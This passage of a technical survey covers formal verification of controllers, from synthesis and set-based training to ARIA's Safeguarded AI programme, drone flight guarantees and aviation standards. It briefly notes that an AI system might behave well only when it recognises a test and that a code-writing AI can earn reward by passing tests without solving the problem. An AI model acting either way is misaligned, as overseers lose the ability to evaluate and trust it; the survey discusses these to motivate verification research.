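These assumptions are not sufficient. After the robot's first crossing, the light may stay green, and the robot cannot know whether the light will turn red at the next step. If the robot waits, it may wait forever, and if it sets off, the light may turn red while it is on the bridge. The engineer has to add another assumption, □◇red. The robot can then wait until the light changes from red to green and set off at once, with two green steps guaranteed.

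The algorithm finds such problems by treating control as a game, as in the computation of shields, but it must also handle recurring goals. To find the states from which the robot can force its way to the east end, the algorithm starts with the set of states at that end. It then adds every state in which some action leads into the set whatever the light does, and repeats this until there are none left to add. It does the same for the west end. It then discards any state at one end from which the robot cannot force its way to the other, and repeats the whole calculation until nothing changes. If the robot's starting state remains, the winning actions form a controller. If not, the calculation gives a winning strategy for the environment, which for the bridge is a light that stays green until the robot moves.

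An engineer can therefore discover before building anything that two requirements conflict or that an assumption is missing. However, Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that synthesis from linear temporal logic can take doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a specification of length n. In 2006, Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar gave a much faster algorithm, polynomial in the number of states, for specifications in which recurring assumptions imply recurring goals, as in the bridge example.

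For a machine that moves continuously, though, the engineer has to divide the state space into cells. As with shields, a machine with many variables needs far too many cells. Synthesis is therefore better suited to choosing routes and modes than to steering.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn the finite model from experience, along with a measure of how far that model departs from the environment, and then apply synthesis to the model. This is a research agenda rather than a working system. The paper supports its feasibility with separate results, such as learned models with measurable error and methods for safely improving a controller within a learned model.

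### Training a network to be easy to verify

When a neural network has to control the system, the designer can still affect how hard the network is to verify. Ordinary training rewards good actions only at sampled states. Set-based training also penalises the network if a small region of states leads to a wide range of outputs. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) introduced the method for networks that learn from examples with known answers. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) extended it to controllers that learn by trial and error.

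Each round of training works roughly as follows:

1. Take a state and surround it with a box that contains every state within ε of it, where ε is the largest measurement error.
2. Push the whole box through the network as a zonotope. The result encloses every output that the network could produce for a state in the box.
3. Compute a penalty from the position and the width of this output set.
4. Adjust the weights so that the centre of the set moves towards a better output and its edges move towards the centre.

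If the correct output is y and the set has centre c, the penalty is

½(c − y)² + (η/ε)·ln(width),

where η determines how much the width matters. The squared term is essential, because a network that always gives the same output has a width of zero and controls nothing.

A narrow output set helps a reachability tool because fewer possible actions lead to fewer possible next states, and the tool carries less error into the next control period. The older alternative, adversarial training, searches for a single bad measurement error near each state and trains the network to withstand it. Wendl and his co-authors found that such networks resisted the kind of attack used in their training but did no better than ordinary ones when reachability analysis covered every possible error. The tools could verify the researchers' own controllers for measurement errors up to 9 times as large as for ordinary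 controllers.

### The navigation benchmark

The 2026 reachability competition included a direct test of set-based training. A robot has to avoid a square obstacle for 6 seconds and finish in a goal region. Sasaki and colleagues report results for two controllers of the same size, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained on sets.

| Tool | Ordinary controller | Set-trained controller |
|---|---|---|
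| CORA | proved, 411.6 s | proved, 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | proved, 134.9 s | proved, 22.5 s |
| JuliaReach | not proved | proved, 7.6 s |
| immrax (no hold) | – | proved, 32.6 s |

CORA took about 180 times as long to verify the ordinary controller as the other one because it had to keep splitting the starting set. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 640 pieces for the ordinary controller and 25 for the other. Both controllers satisfy the safety specification, but the training made the proof faster, and JuliaReach could not complete the proof without that training.

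The team behind the training method also develops CORA, and both use zonotopes, which may partly explain why CORA gained the most. JuliaReach, which comes from another group, also uses zonotopes for the network. CROWN-Reach uses linear bounds, yet its proof still became six times as fast. In a separate set of runs, Wendl and colleagues found that CORA took 423 seconds for the ordinary controller and 2.0 seconds for the set-trained one. The tool NNV could not verify the ordinary controller and took 1,903 seconds for the set-trained one. The benchmark compares only one pair of networks, so the 180-fold speedup may not hold for other machines.

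### What easier proofs cost

A controller with a narrow output set tends to be cautious. Suppose the controller of the cart is u = −Kx and the measured position can be off by up to ε. The possible actions then span 2Kε, so training that penalises width pushes K down. With K = 0.9, the cart gets from 1 to 0.01 in two steps. With K = 0.5, the width is little more than half as large, but the cart needs seven steps to get within 0.01 of zero.

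Wendl and his co-authors saw the same effect with a simulated drone that moves only up and down. The controller trained most strongly for narrow action sets was the most robust. Its stability was provable even for measurement errors of 0.15, although it was trained with errors of 0.1. But it flew more slowly and reached its goal later, and when the measurement errors were small, its guaranteed reward was lower than that of less cautious controllers. Designers can tune this trade-off by changing the weights in the penalty, so they need a realistic estimate of the sensor error before they start.

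Training also takes longer. For the navigation task, ten rounds took 2.4 seconds with the ordinary method and 4.4 seconds with a penalty on the controller's output set. They took 12.4 seconds when the method also passed sets through a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward. The extra time seems acceptable for a controller that engineers will verify many times.

Because the penalty covers one decision at a time, a low penalty is not a proof, and a verifier still has to analyse the closed loop afterwards. No current tool can do that for machines with complicated contact forces, such as the simulated one-legged robot Hopper. For these machines, the team could only show that its controllers held up better under simulated attacks.

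In set-based training of barrier functions, by contrast, a penalty of zero proves that the certificate is valid. However, nobody can predict how long training will take to reach zero. Across the 13 systems that Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested, the average number of training rounds ranged from 16 to 3,187. The highest average was for a linear system with six variables, while a similar system with eight variables averaged 643.

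### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

All these methods need an engineer to supply a model and a specification. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, ask whether the same approach could work for AI systems in general, including ones that are more capable than people. They define a guaranteed safe system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components:

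- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can check.

For cruise control, the world model consists of the equations of motion for the two cars, the specification is the safe distance, and the verifier could be CORA. The proposal extends this scheme to systems whose effects are much harder to describe, such as a chatbot that gives advice or an AI system that designs medicines.

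Dalrymple and his co-authors argue that testing cannot support high confidence in such systems, since testers may miss a serious fault and a capable system might behave well only because it recognises the test. They draw a comparison with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Failure rates later fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers came to understand the theory more deeply.

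They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with all assumptions hidden in the training data and the code |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | Causal models produced by machine learning and tested against models made by people |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
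| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

They place hand-built models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. This seems too high, since an engineer's equations of motion rarely come with a proof that they follow from the laws of physics. The image generators that replaced the camera in proofs about taxiing aircraft are closer to level 1.

A similar scale for specifications runs from none to a complete description of what people might want. Hand-written requirements for limited properties, such as a minimum distance between cars, are at level 3 of 7. The higher levels require a definition of harm, and Dalrymple and his co-authors accept that harm is hard to define. Whether advice harms someone can depend on almost any fact about their life, and people disagree about borderline cases.

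### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics doubt that anybody can write such a world model. Chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which a proof could start. Even with perfect rules, a proof would need accurate data about the current state of the world, such as the condition of a particular patient's cells. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes this point about proposals that depend on a model of human biology. It likens meeting their demands to making a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and notes that researchers do not yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

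Dalrymple and colleagues give several replies. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps implies safety in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A machine that makes a decision every 0.1 seconds takes 36,000 steps in an hour. With ε at one in a million, the guarantee for that hour is 96.5%, and with ε at one in 10,000 it is 2.7%. The calculation is sound, but someone has to measure ε, which is difficult. To support 99.9% safety for an hour by counting errors alone, engineers would need about 3,000 hours of operation in which the model was never wrong.

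One proposal for modelling human behaviour is to list what people might do instead of predicting what they will do. For example, a proof about cruise control can allow the driver ahead to brake at any rate up to some limit. But the longer the list of possible actions, the less anyone can prove. If the model lets a pedestrian step off the pavement into the road at any moment, no car passing at normal speed can be proved safe, so a usable model has to leave some of those moments out.

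They also argue that an AI system can be very dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require accurate models of the world. So if the danger is real, good enough models must be possible. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a harmful plan has to work only once and along one path, whereas a safety proof has to cover every path.

Supporters' most general reply to critics is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that the resulting guarantee will be strong enough to be useful. Supporters also point to how quickly AI systems are learning to write formal proofs. That helps with the verifier, but critics object mainly to the world model.

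The disagreement matters less for many of the machines in earlier sections. A proof about braking needs a few numbers about the car and the road that engineers can measure. The disagreement matters more for an insulin pump, whose model has to describe a patient's metabolism.

Machine learning might supply the missing models, but a model can predict well on average and still be unsafe to rely on. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to infer a world model's safety. Suppose a model assumes that a car can always brake at 6 m/s², which is true on 99 days out of 100. On the other day, the road is icy and the car can brake at only 2 m/s². From 20 m/s, it then needs 100 m to stop, but the model predicts 33 m, so a controller that relies on the model could crash.

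### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt described here to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, the original plan from early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks its outputs against a model and a specification.

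The work had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning that could use those tools, and applications. The tools were mainly for assuring the control of cyber-physical systems.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the second phase of the machine-learning part of the programme. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected. A specialised team seemed much less valuable because these models were likely to have the capabilities it would develop soon anyway. He thought the programme would more likely than not select no team, and a colleague suggested stopping the selection immediately.

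At the same time, the aim of the tools broadened from the control of cyber-physical systems to mathematical assurance in general, including for software and hardware. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration became a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now send data over the internet instead of through dedicated wires, and AI enables more people to carry out sophisticated attacks. He also gave a practical reason for the change. If AI is going to transform society sooner than expected, the programme must have an effect sooner, and information technology provides feedback much faster than physical machinery.

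Nora Ammann, previously the programme's technical specialist, was its director by May 2026. According to her thesis, £18 million intended for machine learning went to the tools instead. She also writes that the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient because timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

The first applications are in cybersecurity, where an American military research programme had already shown that verified software can withstand sustained attacks, even on a helicopter that carries people. Energy, transport and medical devices follow as the tools mature. For these, Ammann describes a familiar design that combines a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for the combination.

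The stated reasons do not include a finding that assured control of physical machines is impossible. But the programme is due to end in late 2027, which leaves little time for a stage that depends on the earlier ones. In May 2026, Ammann said it was still an open question how quickly the methods could move from cybersecurity to other kinds of engineering.

### Letting AI write the model and the proof

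The revised programme assumes that AI systems will write most of the formal models and proofs. A small, trusted program can check each proof, so nobody has to trust the AI system blindly. Ammann thinks certificates are especially promising for machines with neural controllers. An exact proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible, but an AI system could search for a certificate such as a Lyapunov function, which is much easier to check than to find.

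An AI system that learns to write programs can earn a reward by passing the tests without solving the problem. Dalrymple points out in the interview with ARIA that cheating this way is much harder when the system has to supply a proof that covers all cases.

So far, the evidence that AI can do this work comes mostly from outside physical engineering. To show how fast AI can write software, Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that would take people an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Her reading list also includes work on AI-written proofs of olympiad mathematics. For physical systems, the list includes learned certificates such as those for the simulated nine-room building, where researchers trained a network for one task.

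Language models have begun to propose control strategies for physical systems, as in the 2026 work on hybrid games described earlier. In that work, a sound checker can stop a wrong proposal from leading to a false claim.

The protection disappears if the AI also writes the model and nobody reads it. Suppose the AI writes the hybrid program for the braking car and accidentally requires both v ≥ 0 and v < 0 while the car moves. No motion can satisfy both conditions, so the program has no runs in which time passes. The formula [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every run of α, which is easy to prove when nothing can happen. KeYmaera X would correctly accept a proof that a car travelling at 50 m/s, 1 metre from a wall, never hits the wall.

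An engineer can catch this mistake by also requiring a proof of ⟨ctrl; plant⟩(t > 0) for a moving car, which means that time passes in at least one run. Only measurements on the car would reveal subtler errors, such as brakes that are stronger in the model than on a wet road.

Ammann expects the same shift in where trust lies. As AI systems produce more of the proofs, people have to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, because a proof checker can't establish whether those are right. The programme therefore funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and edge cases before they approve a model. It also calls for monitors that compare the model with the machine's sensor data during operation.

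## Evidence from real machines and the demands of regulators

Before anyone relies on a proof about a model, an engineer has to show with measurements that the real machine does only what the model allows. Regulators need that evidence too, because they approve the machine itself.

### Conformance checking

Conformance checking tests whether a machine's recorded behavior stays within the range its model predicts. The engineer records a run, then computes the model's reachable set, which contains every state the model could be in, at the time of each measurement, given the same start and commands. If any measurement lies outside its set, the engineer enlarges the model's disturbance bound until the sets contain every measurement, then repeats the safety proof with the larger bound.

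Suppose the model of the cart is x⁺ = 0.5x + w, where |w| is at most W, and a real cart starts at 0.8.

| | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted with W = 0.1 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.05 to 0.35 | −0.075 to 0.275 |
| Measured | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Predicted with W = 0.12 | 0.28 to 0.52 | 0.02 to 0.38 | −0.11 to 0.31 |

With W = 0.1, the third measurement lies outside the predicted set, and raising W to 0.12 is just enough to include it. The proof that the cart stays on the track holds for any W up to 0.5, so it still applies. If the measurements had required W = 0.6, the engineer would have had to change the machine or give up the claim.

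For larger models, *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear program to find disturbance sets that contain all the measurements while keeping the predictions as tight as possible. Needlessly large sets could make the later safety proof fail. A robot's motion changes abruptly when it touches something, so *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) models contact tasks as a hybrid automaton and fits a separate disturbance set to each mode.

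*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) restates a theorem that this property, called reachset conformance, is both necessary and sufficient for transferring safety from a model to a machine. But the theorem requires the predicted sets to contain everything the machine could do, and an engineer can check only a finite number of recordings, so a conformance test can refute a model but can't prove it correct.

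The choice of software also matters. If an engineer checks conformance with a tool that computes loose sets and later proves safety with one that computes tighter sets, the tighter sets may leave out some of the measurements. The transfer is valid only if the second tool's sets are at least as large as the first's.

Reachset conformance also supports only some kinds of claim. Between the second and third measurements, the real cart moved outwards from 0.30 to 0.31. The model with W = 0.12 can't do this, because from 0.30 it reaches 0.27 at most. Each measurement lies in the model's reachable set for that time, but no single run passes through all three. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) therefore also defines trace conformance, which requires one run of the model to match the whole recording. The cart model needs W = 0.16 to meet this requirement.

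Reachset conformance is enough for the claim "the cart never leaves the track", which concerns one moment at a time, but not for "a cart at 0.3 or further out always moves inwards". The model with W = 0.12 has the second property, but the real cart has just violated it.

### How many recordings are enough

Lützow and colleagues give a bound on how well a model will predict new runs. If engineers fit p numbers to n recordings, the sets will contain every measurement of a new recording with an average probability of at least

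1 − p/(n + 1).

As in conformal prediction, the average is over possible sets of recordings, and the new run must come from the same mix of conditions as the old ones. With six fitted numbers, a probability of 95% requires 119 recordings and 99.9% requires 5,999. A limit of one failure in a billion runs would require about 6 billion recordings, so this evidence has much the same limitation as counting hours without a failure. A measurement outside its set does not necessarily mean an accident, but the safety proof no longer covers that run.

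The team tried the method on a test bench for a car's front brake. They recorded eight brake applications from 100 km/h, for 1.5 seconds each, at different temperatures and with dry, wet or corroded surfaces. An ordinary model with fixed parameters could not describe all these conditions well. When the team fitted one such model to six of the tests, its mean-square error in brake pressure was 8 to 16 times that of models fitted to each of those tests alone.

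They then let six quantities in the model vary and calibrated the allowed variation on the same six tests. The resulting sets also contained the measurements from the two tests they had held back. This is limited support for the model, because both held-back tests used dry, uncorroded brakes at moderate starting temperatures, while the six calibration tests included water, corrosion and more heat. If the fit adjusted only one number for each varying quantity, the formula guarantees just 1 − 6/7, or 14%.

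Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that a useful guarantee would need many more tests, with different braking commands. All eight tests used the same command, a constant pressure of 54 bar, so they don't support a claim about a driver who brakes gently or pumps the pedal.

Engineers often can't test a complete machine until late in its development. The team therefore proved that connecting conformant models in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop preserves reachset conformance. For the brake system, the team treated the hydraulic unit's internal workings as unknown, fitted a neural network to its recorded pressures, and joined the network to a separate model of friction.

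The statistical bound also applies here, with p now the total count of fitted numbers. Two parts with six fitted numbers each need 239 recordings per part for 95%. But the tests of each part must resemble the conditions that part operates under in the finished machine, so friction tests at pressures the hydraulic unit never produces would not count.

After a change such as a software update, the old recordings may no longer apply. An engineer can enlarge the disturbance sets by a margin based on judgement, but has no statistical guarantee until new recordings are made. Retraining a neural network controller raises the same problem, because its commands to the plant may differ from any in the old recordings.

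### SANDO's twelve flights

*SANDO* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026) presents a drone flight planner from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with a safety theorem and measurements of how far the real drone departed from the theorem's assumptions. The planner chooses each path by mathematical optimisation rather than with a neural network, but its proof depends on the same kinds of assumptions as a proof about a learned controller, including limits on sensor error and on what other objects will do.

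SANDO surrounds each obstacle with a region that grows at the obstacle's top speed and plans a path outside all these regions, so it does not rely on predicting where an obstacle will go. For an obstacle with a top speed of 0.6 m/s, the region extends 0.3 m further after half a second and 1.5 m further after 2.5 seconds.

Using the largest region from the start would also be safe, but would leave the drone too little room. In the most crowded simulated environment, a version that did this reached its goal in 30% of runs, while SANDO reached it in every run. Both versions received the obstacles' true current positions.

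Each piece of the path is a curve defined by four control points, and the curve stays within the smallest convex shape that contains them. The planner puts all four points inside a convex corridor that no enlarged obstacle overlaps. This keeps the whole curve inside the corridor, so the proof also covers the moments between planning steps.

News coverage such as New Atlas' *MIT’s drone brain neutralizes hazards in disaster zones* gives one main condition for the guarantee, a reliable limit on the obstacles' speed. The full theorem has five conditions, and the flights met some more fully than others.

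| Assumption | In the flights with moving obstacles |
|---|---|
| No obstacle exceeds a known speed | The limit was 0.6 m/s, and the obstacles moved at about 0.5 m/s |
| Position estimates are off by at most a known amount | The allowance was 0.3 m, and the average error was 0.29 to 0.43 m in the four flights where the team could measure it |
| The drone never underestimates an obstacle's size | The laser scanner often sees only one side of an obstacle |
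| The drone follows its planned path exactly | The typical error was 0.21 to 0.57 m |
| Any moving obstacle that the drone is not yet tracking is in space it has not yet observed | In one flight, the drone began tracking an obstacle only 1.2 seconds before their closest approach |

The 0.3 m allowance has to cover the estimation and path-following errors combined, but each error alone was often that large. Kondo and colleagues conclude that the formal guarantee does not strictly hold on the real drone.

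The drone nevertheless avoided every obstacle in all 12 flights. In four of them, an independent camera system tracked the drone and the obstacle, and their centres were never less than 1.33 m apart. In the other eight, the team had only the drone's own estimates, one of which wrongly placed it in contact with an obstacle. If the flights were independent and equally likely to end in a collision, 12 without one would show only, with 95% confidence, that the collision rate is below about 22%.

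SANDO's speed limit for obstacles is also low for a place with people in it. In one flight, the obstacle was a person walking at about 0.5 m/s, but people commonly walk at around 1.4 m/s. In two seconds, someone at that pace would travel 1.6 m farther than the limit allows. A higher limit would account for this person, but it would also enlarge every region and could leave the planner without a path.

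Simulations exposed failures that the flights did not. When SANDO had to find the obstacles with simulated sensors, it reached the goal without a collision, at its best settings, in eight of ten runs in the easy environment, six of ten in the medium one and four of ten in the hard one. The main cause of failure was that SANDO often recognised moving obstacles too late to plan a way around them.

The guarantee also lasts only until the end of the current plan. If SANDO can't find a new one, the drone completes the old plan and hovers. Unlike a car that has stopped in front of a wall, it may then be hit by a moving obstacle. In the eight flights with several obstacles, the drone never went more than 0.7 seconds without a new plan.

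### Fighter aircraft

Auto GCAS overrides a pilot who is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16 fighters in 2014. The Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credit it with saving more than ten pilots, including some who had lost consciousness.

These rescues are strong evidence that an automatic override can work in service. They don't give a success rate, which would also require a count of the times the override should have acted and didn't. Auto GCAS overrides human pilots, so its record does not show how well a similar system would handle a neural network's mistakes.

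Learned controllers have flown the X-62A, an F-16 modified to test control software. In April 2024, the American military research agency DARPA announced that the controllers had fought mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off, and DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights.

DARPA's announcement describes flight tests, not a proof about the networks. It reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Because the controller changed during the series, the 3/n rule for failure-free runs would not apply even if no flight had failed.

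### Aviation rules

Aviation authorities expect developers of conventional software to connect each function to a written requirement and to show by testing that the software meets it, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains. Since 2011, the supplement DO-333 has let developers replace some of these tests with formal proofs. A neural network can have written requirements too, but nobody can trace an individual weight to one of them.

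The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general rules first. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into four levels. Level 0 systems process information without influencing decisions, those at Level 1 assist people, those at Level 2 act under human oversight, and those at Level 3 operate with little or no human intervention. A neural network that flies an aircraft alone would belong to Level 3.

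In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal prepares the industry for Level 1 and 2 AI, and a second one, planned for 2026, will adapt the framework to particular fields of aviation.

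In June 2026, EASA published a draft of its wider guidance that includes Level 3 for the first time. The draft also adds reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error, and EASA invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Developers using this method to build a controller for an aircraft that flies without a pilot therefore had only draft guidance to work from.

EASA appears to allow formal methods without requiring them. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a study with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, finds that these methods can help meet some of the agency's certification objectives, for example by assessing whether a network is stable and robust and behaves as intended. The study recommends no particular method or tool. The September 2026 conference paper calls for robustness testing, performance monitoring and other evidence in proportion to the risk, but does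 not mention formal methods.

The same paper contains a principle that could favour machine-checked proofs. An AI tool may not need formal approval if an organisation fully and independently verifies its output. If the organisation relies on the output without such a check, the tool needs approval to a standard that matches the risk. An AI system that writes proofs for a small, trusted checker seems to fall under the first rule, although someone would still have to verify the model and the specification.

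In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the US Federal Aviation Administration plans to learn from particular applications first and develop broader standards later. For a new kind of system, the manufacturer and the agency agree case by case on what evidence the manufacturer must supply. The agency has adopted ACAS X, but the adopted system uses a table, so this does not settle how the agency would treat a neural network that does the same job.

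The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have also been working on a standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning.

### Standards for factories and cars

Chemical plants and similar facilities often follow IEC 61511, a standard for the safety systems that shut a process down when it becomes dangerous. Fink, Adiego and colleagues point out in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that the standard does not consider neural networks for this role. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is exploring neural networks for its accelerators and cooling plants.

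The standard therefore contains no method for showing that a network is safe enough to use in a shutdown system. A plant could still use a network for everyday control and conventional equipment for shutdown, an arrangement similar to runtime assurance.

Three newer documents address machine learning: ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, ISO/IEC 24029 on the robustness of neural networks, and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469 on AI and functional safety. According to Fink and colleagues, all three recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. Because this is only a recommendation, manufacturers can still offer other evidence.

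The CERN team also describes how these documents recommend writing a specification. A safety engineer first analyses the risks and states the requirement in ordinary language. A control engineer turns it into a precise condition, such as a temperature limit, and a specialist in formal methods translates that condition into something a verifier can check. The three may have to repeat this several times because they use different technical languages and easily misunderstand one another.

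CERN's work on a cooling tower for the Large Hadron Collider, its largest accelerator, shows what the last step can involve. The engineers wanted to know whether a neural network controller could ever choose a fan speed within a certain range, and they hoped it could. A verifier proves claims about every input, so the specialist asks it to prove that the speed always stays outside the range. A counterexample is an input that makes the network choose a speed within the range.

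A question like this concerns only the network, as do the robustness checks in ISO/IEC 24029, so answering it or passing those checks cannot show that the whole machine is safe. Fink and colleagues treat properties of the closed loop separately. They find no single method that handles every kind of requirement at the scale CERN needs. They left applying the new standards to CERN's neural networks for future work.
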